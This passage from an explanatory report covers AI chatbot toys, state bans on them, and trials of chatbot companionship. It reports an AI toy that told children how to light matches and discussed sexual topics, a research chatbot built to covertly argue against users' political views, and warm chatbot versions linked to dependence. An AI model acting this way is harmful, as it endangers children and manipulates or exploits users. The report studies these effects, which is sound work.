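Kumma's case shows that outside pressure can change a toy quickly. A day after PIRG published its 2025 report, OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, for breaking its rules, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. Within about a month it was on sale again. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG retested the bear, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks.

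The repair applied only to one product. PIRG found similar faults in the panda and the bunny a year later, and NBC News had already tested the bunny. A company that waits for a consumer group to find each fault is testing its toys on its customers' children.

OpenAI's part in this also shows a risk for owners. NBC News found that most makers of popular AI toys say or suggest that they use a model from a leading AI company. If that company cuts off a toymaker, toys that children already own could stop talking even if the toymaker, unlike Moxie's, stays in business.

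### Bans that begin in 2027

California's governor signed a ban on AI chatbot toys on 10 September 2026, and New York's governor signed one on 24 November. According to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), California's ban begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 22 February, too late for the 2026 Christmas season. New York's lasts five years, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

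Until January 2031, California's law bans making or selling any toy that contains a "companion chatbot" (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It defines a toy as a physical product meant for play by children under 16. The ban might therefore not cover a tutoring robot sold to schools, but it would cover a plush rabbit containing the same model. The chatbot definition also excludes smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

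California already requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, and a toy of this kind would probably count as a companion chatbot. The experiment in which children learned that a NAO robot had no feelings suggests that such a notice may reduce their trust in a toy without making them feel less close to it.

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the state's ban on AI chatbot toys, wants a pause so that experts can study the toys' effects on children, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. The Toy Association, which represents the industry, also wants research but opposes a moratorium and is writing its own safety guidelines. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported that a federal bill had been introduced and a Maryland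 bill had failed.

The tests support action against particular toys more clearly than a ban on all of them, since a toy with better filters could presumably pass. The case for a general pause rests on how little anyone knows about a young child's relationship with a talking toy over months or years. But a pause makes these relationships harder to study, because fewer families will own the toys. Researchers may have to rely on toys that families bought before the bans, for as long as the manufacturers keep the servers running.

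## Trials of chatbot companionship lasting weeks

The best evidence about prolonged contact with a language model comes from ordinary chatbots, at least until somebody follows users of talking toys or care-home robots for months. A chatbot needs no charging, technician or care worker, so researchers can randomly assign a thousand people to different versions of it and question them over a month, which hardly anyone has done with a language-model robot.

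Most participants in these trials are healthy adults at a phone or computer. They take part in open conversation, so the trials don't test touch or movement.

### Mitsuku and Replika

Scripted chatbots lost their appeal much as scripted robots did. Tilburg University describes a study in which Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis tested whether people could become friends with the scripted chatbot Mitsuku. They asked 118 people, mostly students, to talk to it every other day for three weeks. After each of seven conversations, participants rated, among other things, how much they liked Mitsuku, how much they told it about themselves and how intimate the exchange felt. These ratings declined over the seven conversations, so a study of only the first would have overstated Mitsuku's lasting appeal.

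*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* reports interviews with 25 people over 12 weeks about Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. Their relationships with it formed gradually, though at very different speeds. The variety of things Replika could do with people seemed to help bring them closer to it, which fits the QRIO study, in which toddlers lost interest when the robot offered little variety. These results differ from those of Croes and Antheunis, but they told people to talk to Mitsuku, while the Replika study examined people who were forming a relationship, so the choice of participants could explain much of the difference.

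### Enjoyment fell while sadness at parting rose

The most informative trial of this kind is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In it, 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the national population, talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers varied how hard the model tried to form a relationship with the user. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they found a pattern in those numbers that corresponded to seeking a relationship. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They produced five versions, ranging from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 as the unaltered model.

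The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could access their earlier conversations. The table compares all the warm versions with all the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 on average | Warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
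| Helpful | No clear difference | No clear change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 on average | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 on average | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | – |

As the weeks passed, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, yet they felt sadder at parting from the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction, usually in a much more severe form.

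The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. An approaching end could make people sad, as it did Jibo's owner Christal White, even if they had not grown steadily more dependent beforehand. In either case, a company that withdraws a product could sadden its users.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This is better evidence than a rating because they had to give up time to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once, which suggests that more than politeness was involved. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and the warm versions, taken together, did not produce clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

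Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed:

| Enjoyment | Sadness at parting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The researchers treat the last pattern as a possible sign of developing dependence. Having a warm version instead of a cold one raised the share of people who showed it by roughly four percentage points, or about one extra person in 23. With a warm version and personal conversations together, the increase was one extra person in 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis, since someone who grew slightly bored and was slightly sad in the final week could fit it, and plenty of people with cold versions fitted it too.

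Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of about +0.5, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.3. A developer who chose between versions by asking people after one conversation would overestimate how much those people would enjoy the warmer version a month later.

Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered them, but its memory did not affect how engaging or likeable they found it. By contrast, the robot Hero may have held children's interest longer by remembering them, perhaps because nine-year-olds care more about a secret handshake than adults do about having a detail remembered.

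After the month, people who had used warm versions rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious, and 5 points higher for actually being conscious, than those who had used cold versions, although most still thought it was not conscious. A warm chatbot may seem to have a mind for longer than a predictable robot does, partly because so many of its sentences refer to feelings.

The researchers found no clear difference between the warm and cold versions in their effects on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm was probably small. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed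 politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner but gave everyone a chatbot. So did researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI in another four-week trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, divided 981 adults among nine groups, about 109 in each, by combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation:

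- text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice
- personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant liked

The team asked people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported some advantages for voice over text, and people who remember the first headlines may still believe this. Given the revised result, makers of talking robots have no good reason to expect a voice alone to make people less lonely or more dependent.

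The team did find that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But participants chose how much to use it, so this doesn't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes. A breakup, for example, might have made a participant lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more. Greater trust in the chatbot and attraction to it also went with greater dependence, but participants either brought these feelings to the study or developed them on their own.

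*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)*, with 183 participants, is easy to misread in a similar way. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They also tended to want social connection more. Random assignment to a chatbot does not randomise how humanlike a person finds it, so the desire for connection could explain both the perception and the reported impact.

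### Why lonely people and AI friends go together

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey that raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, with more than 16,000 respondents aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had a human friend.

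The link with loneliness would appear even if AI companions had no effect on anyone, as long as lonely people were more likely to try them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 lonely young people try an AI companion, but only 25 of 100 others do. Then 67% of users are lonely (50 of 75), compared with 40% of non-users (50 of 125). In this example loneliness led people to AI, but a reader who sees only the two percentages might think AI had made them lonely.

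Gallup also found that young people without any of the kinds of friendship it asked about were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. A third explanation is that people in that position might both feel lonelier and have more reason to confide in a chatbot. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell from their findings which of these explanations is right. Surveying the same people again a year later would help, though less than an experiment that changes whether people use AI.

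In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again.

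This is much stronger evidence that AI use can affect loneliness, though the effect was small and participants knew which group they were in. But 84% said they used AI mostly for productivity, so the result is not evidence about AI friendship. Some participants said that without AI they had asked other people for help. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact by answering questions well, even if it doesn't pretend to feel affection.

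Another trial compared a companion chatbot with cheaper alternatives, as the Australian researchers compared Paro with a plush toy. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, one talked daily to a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and one wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. The journal comparison is more useful to anyone buying a chatbot, because it suggests that the chatbot added little to the effect of a small daily routine. The comparison with texting a student is less even, because a student might suggest meeting for lunch.

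### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An assistant that someone talks to every day might also gradually change their opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

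Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Some of the effect of an open conversation probably fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI (2025)*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the same share of the 21 points lasted, opinion would have moved by about 8 or 9 points after a month, far more than covert persuasion achieved in two months.

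The weak covert effect is reassuring about slow, unnoticed influence on politics, but it is less clear why the effect was weak. The chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, and people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot they use for recipes and emails. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That argument is weaker for a device such as ElliQ or Robin, which starts conversations itself. The trial also did not test views on whether to buy a subscription or take a pill, which may be easier or harder to change than views on policy.

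### Can healthy adults stand in for residents and young children?

These trials are most useful for ruling out simple assumptions. An adult can enjoy a chatbot less and still be sadder to lose it, so a care home cannot assume that a resident who is bored with a talking robot won't miss it. A manufacturer also needs its own evidence before promising that warm conversation will improve a resident's well-being, because it did not improve the average adult's in a month. The trials are much weaker evidence of how large or common any effect would be.

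Memory is the most obvious difference. A resident with dementia who forgets earlier sessions might keep finding the machine new, as with Paro, but forgetting could also change how she experiences its loss. Kirk's participants knew when their conversations would end and could say goodbye, whereas a resident may forget the warning and discover several times that the machine is gone.

Age may matter even without dementia. Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the trial. But this is also a correlation, and a 70-year-old who volunteers for an online experiment is likely to be healthier and more comfortable with computers than most people in a nursing home.

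How a talking machine affects human contact depends on what human company is available. ChatGPT users who gave up AI could ask a friend or colleague for help instead. A care-home resident whose care worker is busy may have nobody to ask, so the machine might replace little human contact. But she might lose a great deal of contact if staff and relatives visited less because she already had something to talk to. No trial of independent adults can settle this, because it depends on how staff and relatives respond to the machine.

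Young children differ even more from the people studied. Gallup's youngest respondents were 15, and the MIT and British trials enrolled adults. Most adults began with a fairly settled view that AI is not conscious, and a month of warm conversation shifted it a little. Many eight-year-olds already thought the toy robot Cozmo could be happy or angry, although it could not hold a conversation. Children are also still learning how friends behave, including that they get bored, want a turn and sometimes say no. A loneliness questionnaire after four weeks would not show whether an always-agreeable companion had interfered with that learning.

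Even in adults, the trials involved little contact. At the minimum of five minutes a day, Fang's participants would have spent less than two and a half hours with the chatbot over four weeks. The 20 conversations in the British trial took about 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes in total. A child with a talking toy in the bedroom could spend more time with it in a single weekend.

Average results can also hide rare, serious reactions. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population and that reports of mental-health crises suggest some vulnerable users can be harmed. If one person in 5,000 had such a reaction, a trial with 2,028 people would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by starting with people who have mild cognitive impairment and can still consent, and by asking a relative or care worker to report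 changes the participant might not notice or remember.
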